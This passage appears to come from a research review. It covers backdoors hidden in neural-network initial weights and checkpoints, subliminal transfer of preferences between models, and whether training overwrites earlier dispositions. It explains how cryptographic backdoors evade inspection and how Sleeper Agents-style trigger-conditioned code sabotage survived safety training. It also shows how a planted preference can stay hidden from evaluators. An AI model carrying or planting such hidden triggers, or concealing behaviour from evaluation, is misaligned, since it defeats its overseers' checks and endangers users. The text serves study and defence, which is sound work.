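These white-box proofs apply to networks whose first layer keeps its random initial values. They show that a backdoor can be hidden in random weights, but not that it would survive if training changed those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this question open, and Collins and colleagues didn't test it.

A rough calculation suggests that the random-feature backdoor would be fragile. In the published construction, a secret vector with k nonzero coordinates has length 2√k. Suppose training changes the first-layer weights by amounts unrelated to the secret vector, with a typical size of δ times the initial weights. The half-turn is then off by about 2δ√k turns, and on average the reversal keeps this share of its strength:

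exp(−8π²kδ²)

| Relative change in the first layer | Secret with 10 coordinates | 100 coordinates | 1,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 92% | 45% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.04% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

A secret with more coordinates should make the hidden pattern harder to find, but it also makes the backdoor less persistent, because a smaller change in the weights destroys it.

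Lazy training might preserve the backdoor, because the first layer of a very wide network can end within 1% of its initial values. The changes may also not be random relative to the secret vector. Gradient steps move each first-layer unit's weights only along the training inputs, so the half-turns would stay intact if all those inputs were perpendicular to the secret vector. Weight decay would still disrupt them, because shrinking every weight by 10% has the same effect as the random 10% change in the table, and the earlier 20,000-step recipe shrinks the initial weights by 28%.

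This calculation covers only the published construction. An attacker who expected further training might design a sturdier one, and no proof rules that out.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoor can survive gradient descent. Training data practically never contain a valid signature, so the part of the network that checks signatures always produces the same output during training. If that part ends in a ReLU or threshold unit whose output stays at zero, the weights in that part receive no gradient and don't change, while the rest of the network can keep learning.

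"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves, more generally, that any network can be rewritten so that it computes the same function but gradient descent can't change it. The rewritten network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one vote, which can't change the output, so the gradient for every weight is exactly zero.

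A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it learned nothing. The theorem also covers only losses calculated from the network's outputs, so weight decay, which acts directly on the weights, could still change the network.

### A frozen layer that compresses its input

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa avoid the problem of persistence by requiring the first layer to stay frozen, though many trained layers can follow it. Their backdoor also has a different effect, making two distinct inputs produce almost the same output, which could lead an image-matching system to treat an altered picture as the original.

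The first layer multiplies n input numbers by a random matrix to produce m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. There are 2ⁿ vectors of length n whose entries are each +1 or −1, so many that the matrix maps some of them extremely close to zero. Adding one of these vectors to an input barely changes what the later layers receive, and therefore barely changes the output.

Every honest random matrix of this shape contains such vectors, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find a comparably good one efficiently. A dishonest developer can generate the matrix and one of these vectors together. The resulting model has the same weakness as an honest one, except that the developer knows how to exploit it.

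This makes the backdoor statistically undetectable, meaning that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The total variation distance between the two is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest difference any test can have between its probability of flagging a backdoored model and its probability of flagging a clean one.

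Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of the backdoor by how much closer together the key holder can bring two outputs than an efficient attacker without the key. It is at least about

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Strength therefore grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. Ignoring the constants again and setting β to 1 gives these values:

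| Inputs n | First-layer outputs m | Guaranteed strength | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10²⁷ | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10²⁹⁶ | 0.03 |

The top row has the dimensions of the network that Bogdanov and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. A strength below 1 is no advantage, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. In practice, they could bring the outputs for an original and an altered picture orders of magnitude closer together than those for other pictures of the same kind of clothing. They left calculating how detectable this was to future work. A simple classifier applied to the network's outputs reached about 89% accuracy, which shows that a network with this unusual first layer can learn.

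Bogdanov and colleagues also tested single random layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted vector came 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best vector that three search algorithms found. A matrix of this size with no planted vector would almost certainly contain no vector that good, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the planting. They think it plausible that no efficient inspector could, but they haven't proved it.

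Keeping the layer frozen matters just as much in these experiments. If its weights changed randomly by 1%, the planted vector would be between one and three times as good as the best vector the algorithms found, instead of hundreds of millions of times better.

The key holder's control is also fairly limited. The key is one fixed pattern of noise that the holder can add to an input without changing the output, but it doesn't let the holder choose the output.

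The same backdoor can also prove ownership. The developer reveals the secret vector, and anyone can run the model on that vector and on an input of all zeros to check that the two outputs are nearly equal. Unlike a seed commitment, this doesn't require publishing a record before training. But it works only once, because the vector is no longer secret after it is revealed. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the developer prove repeatedly that they know the vector without revealing it.

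### Rearranging weights to sabotage training

Tampering with the initial weights can also prevent a network from learning well. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) drew weights at random as usual, then rearranged them within each weight matrix. This left the mean, variance and overall distribution of the weights unchanged.

The rearrangement groups the small and negative weights together so that most ReLU units output zero on nearly every input. A unit that always outputs zero receives no gradient, so training can't repair it. The network is left with few working units, which limits what it can learn. Accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly above 50% on Fashion-MNIST, from over 98% to about 50% on handwritten digits, and from 65% to about 50% for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

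In a milder version, fully connected networks either failed completely or eventually reached normal accuracy. Grosse and colleagues conclude that networks can recover if their weights have some chance of being updated. Ten working units were enough for normal accuracy on handwritten digits, and twelve were enough on Fashion-MNIST. A bad initialization may therefore only slow training, though it can ruin training if it blocks the gradients.

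This sabotage is easy to detect, even though the overall statistics look normal. If half the rows contain only the negative weights, the average weight in those rows is about 0.8 standard deviations below zero. In a normally initialized layer with 784 inputs, a row's average typically differs from zero by about 0.036 standard deviations. Shuffling the weights again before training would undo the attack.

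The harder part is thinking to look for sabotage at all. Grosse and colleagues examined 115 relevant questions about failing networks on programming forums. Only four had answers that might have exposed such sabotage, and in three of those the network was failing much more obviously than a sabotaged one would.

### Tampered starting checkpoints

Backdoors in pretrained checkpoints are a more immediate concern than backdoors in random initial weights, because developers routinely fine-tune models that others have trained. A checkpoint backdoor also has to survive only fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights very little, rather than all of pretraining.

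Two studies from 2026 extend the work of Goldwasser and colleagues to trained image classifiers, but both change the weights after training. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add random noise to a pretrained model's weights to hide the backdoor. In their proof, they compare the backdoored model with a clean model that has similar noise added to its weights.

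In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that this noisy model is not a natural standard of comparison, since ordinary training wouldn't produce it. Their method strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture, but don't prove, that inspectors can't detect the change.

Neither study shows whether a backdoor planted in a random initialization can survive training. Eggen and colleagues did, however, test five defences on trained checkpoints of a ResNet and a vision transformer. These included fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. None removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

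Similar evidence comes from language models. Cai and colleagues trained a fingerprint into Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it survived further fine-tuning. A harmful response to an input that rarely appears in fine-tuning data could persist in the same way.

An attacker can also create a backdoored checkpoint by poisoning the training data, adding a trigger pattern to some examples and giving them the wrong label. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong the trigger must be in a simplified model. If a fraction π of the examples in one class are poisoned, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2) when the network's features stay fixed and as π^(−1/4) when the network learns features. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. They found the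 same advantage for feature learning in experiments on three image data sets.

Feature learning therefore makes it easier to plant a backdoor through data, but would probably damage one hidden in the random first layer. So results on poisoned data aren't evidence that initialization backdoors persist.

### Making the randomness trustworthy

The most direct remedy is to stop the developer from choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them, that the developer prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers generate them together.

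If the client supplies a seed and both sides agree on the code that turns it into weights, the developer gets an ordinary random matrix with no secret vector, and would have to search for one like anybody else. When the first layer stays frozen, the client can easily check it by generating the layer from the seed and comparing it with the first layer of the finished model. If training changes the first layer, the client also needs evidence that training began from those weights.

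The agreed code has to be trustworthy too, since even a standardized random number generator, Dual EC DRBG, turned out to have a backdoor.

When the developer and client don't trust each other, they can generate the seed jointly. For example, the developer commits to a secret number, the client then announces another, and they add the two to get the seed. The seed is unpredictable as long as one of them chose at random. The developer could still refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, so they have to agree to treat a refusal as a failure. If several servers generate the seed together, at least one has to be honest.

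A proof that the whole computation was correct would give the client more assurance, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only if both sides agreed on the algorithm in advance, and a client that relies on the developer's expertise may not know which architecture, data or settings to insist on. Drawing the initial weights honestly at random does not prevent poisoned data or changes made after training.

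Further training takes less compute, but it isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. It might disrupt the known initialization backdoors if it changes the first layer enough, but the signature backdoor can survive any amount of gradient descent. The client wouldn't know which kind the network had.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that leaves the weights alone. The client adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy, and averages the outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation s, the averaged outputs for two inputs x and x′ can differ by at most

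(e√2/s) · ‖x − x′‖

This guarantee holds even for a maliciously designed model, but the client must know roughly how large a change the backdoor uses. It no longer helps if the attacker can make larger changes without anyone noticing.

The noise may also have to be very large. The secret vector in Collins and colleagues' main model has length 6.3. To guarantee that it changes the averaged output by at most 0.5, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 49, roughly 24 times the typical change that the vector makes to a single coordinate. That much noise could easily drown out the input. Less noise might be enough in practice, but Collins and colleagues didn't test this defence. Averaging also requires about 740 runs of the model per input to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, by the standard bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use.

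Averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of an input wouldn't stop the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe. Adding their secret vector to any input, even a noisy one, leaves the output almost unchanged. Each noisy copy of the original input therefore gives nearly the same output as that copy with the vector added, so the averages are nearly the same too.

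## Whether training overwrites earlier dispositions

The strong version of the overwriting claim is that, after enough training, a model's dispositions depend only on the training data and procedure. Its earlier dispositions then make no difference, even in situations the data never covered. The weak version is that training can replace a disposition in the situations the data does cover. Every successful fine-tuning run supports the weak version, so the dispute is about the strong one.

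Das and colleagues come close to the strong form of this view when they write that the regularizers that improve generalization also erase the memory of initialization. However, their evidence covers only the effect of initial scale on accuracy. They also describe a milder view as common in large-scale training, which is that initialization matters mostly because it keeps training stable and has little influence on which function the network learns.

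Both statements concern random weights. The claim is more contentious for trained checkpoints, because these have dispositions from an earlier stage of training.

### Random networks favour simple functions

A randomly initialized network has no learned goals to overwrite. Its only dispositions are a tendency to compute some functions rather than others and accidental preferences, such as a language model's preference for certain tokens.

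Drawing weights at random can strongly favour a simple function, even in a single unit. Suppose a unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 127 possible inputs besides all zeros. Choosing the output for each by coin toss would give 0 every time with probability 2⁻¹²⁷, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. But if the seven weights are drawn at random, they are all negative with probability 1/128, and the unit then outputs 0 on every input.

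Researchers call the tendency of networks to compute simple functions simplicity bias, and Das and colleagues cite several studies that found it in deep networks. The bias comes from the architecture and the rule for drawing the initial weights, so it doesn't depend on a particular seed. Even if training erased every trace of a network's seed, the network might still compute a simple function, because most other seeds would have led to one too.

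### Does the route to a solution matter?

Many different functions fit the same training data. One view is that training picks among them roughly as you would by drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often each function would appear among these networks with how often SGD found it. Almost no random network fits a real data set, so they estimated the sampling frequencies mathematically. The two sets of frequencies were strongly correlated, and the choice of optimizer made a smaller difference.

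The opposing view is that outcomes are path-dependent, meaning that the starting point and early steps of training can decide which solution a run reaches. Sampling weights at random can give different results from training them. For example, a unit with two inputs starts with random weights and has to output 1 on the input (1, 0). Among random draws of the weights that already meet this requirement, 75% also output 1 on (1, 1).

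Suppose gradient descent trains the unit in tiny steps and stops as soon as the answer is right. Half the units are right from the start and don't change. The others stop with their first weight barely above zero, so their answer on (1, 1) depends on the sign of the second weight. Overall, 62.5% of the trained units output 1 on (1, 1). With the usual classification loss, which keeps increasing the first weight after the answer is right, the share approaches 100%.

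If training resembles sampling from the networks that fit the data, runs with different seeds, data orders and optimizers should behave alike even on unusual inputs. An early disposition would last only if it were common among those networks. If the result instead depends on the path training takes, runs that perform equally well on ordinary tests may behave very differently on other inputs.

A fine-tuning experiment provides good evidence for such differences. In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies differed only in the order of their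 training examples and in the initial random weights of a small output layer.

The experiments on initialization scale are also evidence against the sampling view. Because of the normalization layers, networks with small and large initial weights computed nearly the same range of functions before training, so the sampling view would predict nearly the same accuracy afterwards. But when the networks were trained with SGD at a low learning rate, accuracy depended strongly on the initial scale. Defenders of the sampling view can reply that this training setup was deliberately extreme, and that the gap vanished under a well-tuned one. Language models started from different seeds also wrote more alike the longer they trained.

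The two views may partly answer different questions. Das and colleagues note that Mingard and colleagues separate why large networks generalize at all from how to improve networks that already do. Simplicity bias is a plausible answer to the first question, but it gives much less reason to expect two well-trained models to behave alike in a rare situation.

### Initial weights prepared for a task

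A set of initial weights can carry a much more specific bias if someone optimizes it in advance. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, did this with 430 models of four architectures, using a method called Meta-SGD. The method draws a small learning task, takes one training step on it,

w′ = w₀ − α ⊙ ∇L(w₀)

and then adjusts w₀ and α so that w′ will do better on new examples of the same task. Here α holds a separate step size for each weight, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. After thousands of tasks, w₀ is a starting point from which a single step goes a long way.

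In one experiment, models had to learn a rule such as "red and not striped" from five labelled objects. Models with random initial weights reached between 64% and 73% accuracy after 200 steps, depending on the architecture and on how the objects were presented. Models whose initial weights had been learned beforehand reached 82% to 86% after one step. On a task with 20 kinds of handwritten characters and five examples of each, transformers improved from 12% to 90%. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains a network less than its initial weights do. However, the method also learned the step sizes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the initial weights alone.

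The planted bias could also be harmful. In another task, the models had to work out remainders, such as what is left after dividing a number by 7. After preparation on divisors from 1 to 20, Bencomo and colleagues tested the models on divisors from 21 to 40. These are the mean squared errors of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, when they received noisy answers for all 100 numbers in the range:

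| Starting point | Training steps | Divisors 1–20 | Divisors 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared weights | 1 | 0.018 | 112.8 |
| Random weights | 1 | 4.3 | 37.6 |
| Random weights | 10 | 2.2 | 21.8 |

On the unfamiliar divisors, the prepared network did three times worse than a randomly initialized one after the same number of steps. Plots from a similar LSTM show why, because its predictions followed curves like those for the small divisors even though the data clearly did not.

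The bias held against contrary evidence for one training step, but Bencomo and colleagues didn't train the prepared networks longer to see when it would disappear, so their results don't test the overwriting claim. The results do show that initial weights can make a network ready to learn something it doesn't yet do. In earlier work that Bencomo and colleagues cite, a network with prepared weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, compared with about 20,000 for a network with random weights.

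### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered an effect of the starting point that they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any reference to owls from the output. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers, it began to prefer owls too.

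Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat preference did so in 2.9%. A student of the cat-loving teacher did so in 91.1%.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a liking for cats by training on numbers generated by a teacher model that likes them. The student had no special liking for cats beforehand, so this isn't an old disposition surviving training. It still bears on the overwriting claim, because the same numbers have much less effect on a student that starts from a different model. If the starting model matters in this way, final dispositions can't depend only on the training data and procedure.

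Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It assumes that a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss. The student then takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Under these conditions, the student's step never points away from the teacher's.

The reason is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let Δ be the teacher's step and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on the student's inputs. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. The student's step is therefore δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where η is its learning rate, and

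δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Since the teacher moved in the direction that reduces L fastest, a student that moves partly in the same direction also reduces L, at least for a small enough step. This holds even if the student's inputs have nothing to do with L. The inner product of the two steps is zero only if the teacher's step made no difference to the outputs that the student imitates.

Suppose two linear models, a teacher and a student, each have two weights that start at (0, 0). The teacher learns to output 1 on the input (1, 0), which gives it the weights (1, 0). The student trains only on the input (1, 2), for which the teacher also outputs 1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the student's weights to (0.1, 0.2), so its output on (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.1 although it never trained on that input.

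A student that starts with weights (0, 3) outputs 6 on (1, 2), so it has to lower its output to match the teacher's. Training moves its weights to (−0.5, 2), and its output on (1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.5, farther from the teacher's output of 1. The student still imitates the teacher correctly on the training input, but most of the difference it corrects comes from its different starting point rather than from what the teacher learned.

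### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the effect step by step in that setting. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of pure noise.

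Across 100 seeds, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, without having trained on any digits or labels. Guessing would give about 10%. The theorem covers only one step, but the students trained for about 300. At 78% of these steps, the direction that improved the imitation also improved digit classification, though the alignment was very slight, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component that improved classification from every step that had one, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students imitated the auxiliary outputs as well as before.

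The explanation depends on the teacher staying fairly close to the shared initialization. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied ordinary and quantum models, reports that students improved at first as the teacher learned more, but got worse once the teacher moved too far from that initialization for the linear approximation to hold.

The effect can vanish when the initial weights differ. In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues found 75% accuracy with a shared initialization and 9.5% with a different one. They call shared initialization a strict prerequisite.

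In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave a student network new random weights in both hidden layers but kept the output layer's weights. The student still learned to classify digits if there were enough auxiliary outputs, even when it was a convolutional network and the teacher was not. When they changed only the weights leading to the ten digit outputs, accuracy fell to chance.

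Li, Ying and colleagues' 9.5% result may be due to mismatched output weights, rather than a need for the two networks to share their whole initialization. The student never trains its digit outputs, so their weights stay at their initial values. If these differ from the teacher's, the student can reproduce the teacher's internal representation perfectly and still give the wrong digits.

### Why language models pick up the trait

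One proposed explanation of what carries the trait in language models was that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persisted without the entangled tokens, and traced it to the roughly 5% of positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers.

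In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. They also found that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the teacher's vector while it generated the numbers used to train the students, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

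This also suggests why different models rarely share traits in this way. A vector that represents cats in one model affects its choice of numbers through connections specific to that model. Steering vectors from another model, OLMo, made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

Some of these connections seem to be accidental. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became considerably stronger, although the noise barely changed the model's preferences. Shared randomness can therefore strengthen transfer even when it has no meaning. The noise was added after pretraining, so this doesn't show that the original random initialization still plays the same role by that point.

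The effect is also fragile. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), transfer was strongest when the matrices that LoRA adds had an intermediate rank, and it vanished when all the weights were trained. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo later observed transfer with full fine-tuning, which contradicts the earlier paper's title. They also observed it with plain SGD, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective.

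### Must teacher and student share a random start?

Two copies of Qwen share both their initial random weights and everything they learned in pretraining. To separate the effects of initialization and pretraining, Tang and colleagues used models whose initial weights and pretraining data varied independently. They had to retrain two of these models because the released Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights turned out to have the same initial weights.

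For each kind of pair, they trained many students on number lists under different settings and counted how many ended with a stronger preference than every control student. The increases are medians among those students:

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: increase | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
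| Only initial weights | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Only data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| None of these | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The last row shows that students can acquire the preference without sharing the teacher's initialization. The second row is more relevant to persistence because, among the Pythia models, students that shared only the teacher's initial weights acquired the preference more than twice as often as students that shared neither the initial weights nor the data order. If this holds up, the random initialization still affects how a fully pretrained model responds to new data, which is a functional effect and not just a statistical trace.

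The OLMo models show no such advantage. This may be because they were trained on different text, whereas the Pythia models were trained on the same text in a different order. The Pythia result also rests on a handful of pretrained models, no matter how many students Tang and colleagues trained from them.

Sharing the whole pretrained model had a far larger effect in both families, so most of the compatibility between teacher and student must come from pretraining. Results from different stages of pretraining support this. Tang and colleagues took each teacher and its student from the same checkpoint of a small Pythia model, so the two always began with identical weights. Transfer was weak after 25,000 steps of pretraining and rose sharply only much later. If closeness to the random initialization were the main cause, we would expect transfer to be strongest early in pretraining and then weaken.

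Other recent work also reports weak transfer between unrelated models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

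The results change when students learn from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of its finished text. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage in this case for students that shared the teacher's model. Some of the signal is quite explicit, because the teacher assigns higher probabilities to animal names even when none appears in the text. When the researchers excluded those names, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared.

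A student model can also gain abilities by training on a teacher's full probabilities. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict sets of four numbers with an average error of 1.05. A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's filtered probabilities for continuing unrelated word lists, reached an error of 3.73. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen words reached 5.88, which was worse than always guessing the average.

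### Removing behaviour that training put in

The best-known test of whether later training removes a disposition is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training methods: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

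The hidden behaviour survived further training, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the prompts the researchers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

This result is a clear but limited counterexample to the strong overwriting claim. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose and tied it to a specific trigger, so ordinary safety examples had little direct effect on it. Dispositions that a model picks up by accident may not be as separate from the rest of its behaviour.

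Planted behaviour isn't always so durable. Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended, a trigger that depends on when events happened rather than on a fixed phrase. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this behaviour fairly effectively. It worked less well on behaviour triggered by simple phrases, though the difference was smaller in the larger of their models. Whether planted behaviour survives therefore depends on the kind of trigger as well as the amount of later training.

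Other studies found that fine-tuning often hides earlier behaviour without removing it. Samyak Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models so that they seemed to lose an ability, then found that a little more training restored it. They describe the change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remained largely intact.

Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found a similar pull toward pretrained behaviour. They fine-tuned models on desirable answers and then on undesirable ones. Performance dropped quickly at first, then more slowly as the models neared their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Their explanation is that pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so a small later data set can undo fine-tuning more easily than pretraining.

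This drift is a tendency to return to what the network learned in pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the network also tends to return to its random initialization. It even supports a version of the overwriting claim, in which pretraining overwrites whatever came before and fine-tuning is too short to do the same.

### From weights to dispositions and back

A model's dispositions can change even when all its original weights are preserved, so those weights alone are not enough to predict how it will behave after training. LoRA fine-tuning, for example, leaves every original weight unchanged. Nief and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA to fine-tune a model on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. When the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, as it had during fine-tuning, 97.9% of the model's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves.

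Removing the added matrices restores the original model exactly, which supports the view that old dispositions persist. In models trained with Qwen's standard prompt, Nief and colleagues found that switching the matrices off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The old disposition is therefore recoverable, which matters if an attacker can alter the model. But the model doesn't act on it while the matrices are in place, so recoverable and active dispositions need separate tests.

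The reverse inference, that a disposition is gone because behaviour has changed, is at least as risky. When Nief and colleagues tested the same student without a system prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 13.0% of its answers, and with Qwen's standard prompt in 0.9%. These rates are close to those of students trained with other prompts. An evaluator who used only Qwen's prompt would have concluded that the model had no special liking for wolves.

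Relearning offers a more sensitive test. Suppose a model needs 5,000 examples to acquire a disposition, apparently loses it during later training, and then reacquires it from 200. If a comparison model that never had the disposition goes through the same later training and still needs about 5,000 examples, then something that helps the model learn the disposition must have survived. Without that comparison, the later training might have made the model a faster learner in general. Even with it, faster relearning would show only that the disposition was easy to bring back, not that it had been influencing the model all along.

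Dispositions can also outlast the weights that first produced them. A model trained from fresh random weights on an older model's outputs may acquire the older model's dispositions, so comparing the two models' weights can't rule out shared dispositions, even when it correctly shows that the weights are unrelated.

Those who think training overwrites earlier dispositions have a strong reply to much of this evidence. The clearest cases of persistence involve planted triggers or fairly brief fine-tuning, whereas pretraining changes a model over trillions of tokens. Random weights have no goals, and the traces of the random seed measured so far are tiny. A disposition that affects behaviour often enough to matter will probably also affect the training loss or the reward, and training will then act on it.

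Opponents can reply that training overwrites a disposition only if it affects behaviour during training. A disposition that matters in one conversation in a million may never produce a gradient, yet it may matter a great deal in that conversation. Longer training doesn't help if the added examples still leave the situation out. The simplest case is linear regression without weight decay, where gradient descent leaves the weights at their initial values in any direction the training inputs don't span.

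The disagreement is therefore largely about how far training generalizes beyond its examples. If learning to be honest in ordinary conversations also changes a model's behaviour in rare ones, training can overwrite dispositions that its examples never elicit. The results on planted triggers suggest that this happens for only some triggers. A fairer test for unplanted dispositions would start from checkpoints that acquired different habits through ordinary training, give them all the same long further training, and compare them in situations that the further training didn't cover.
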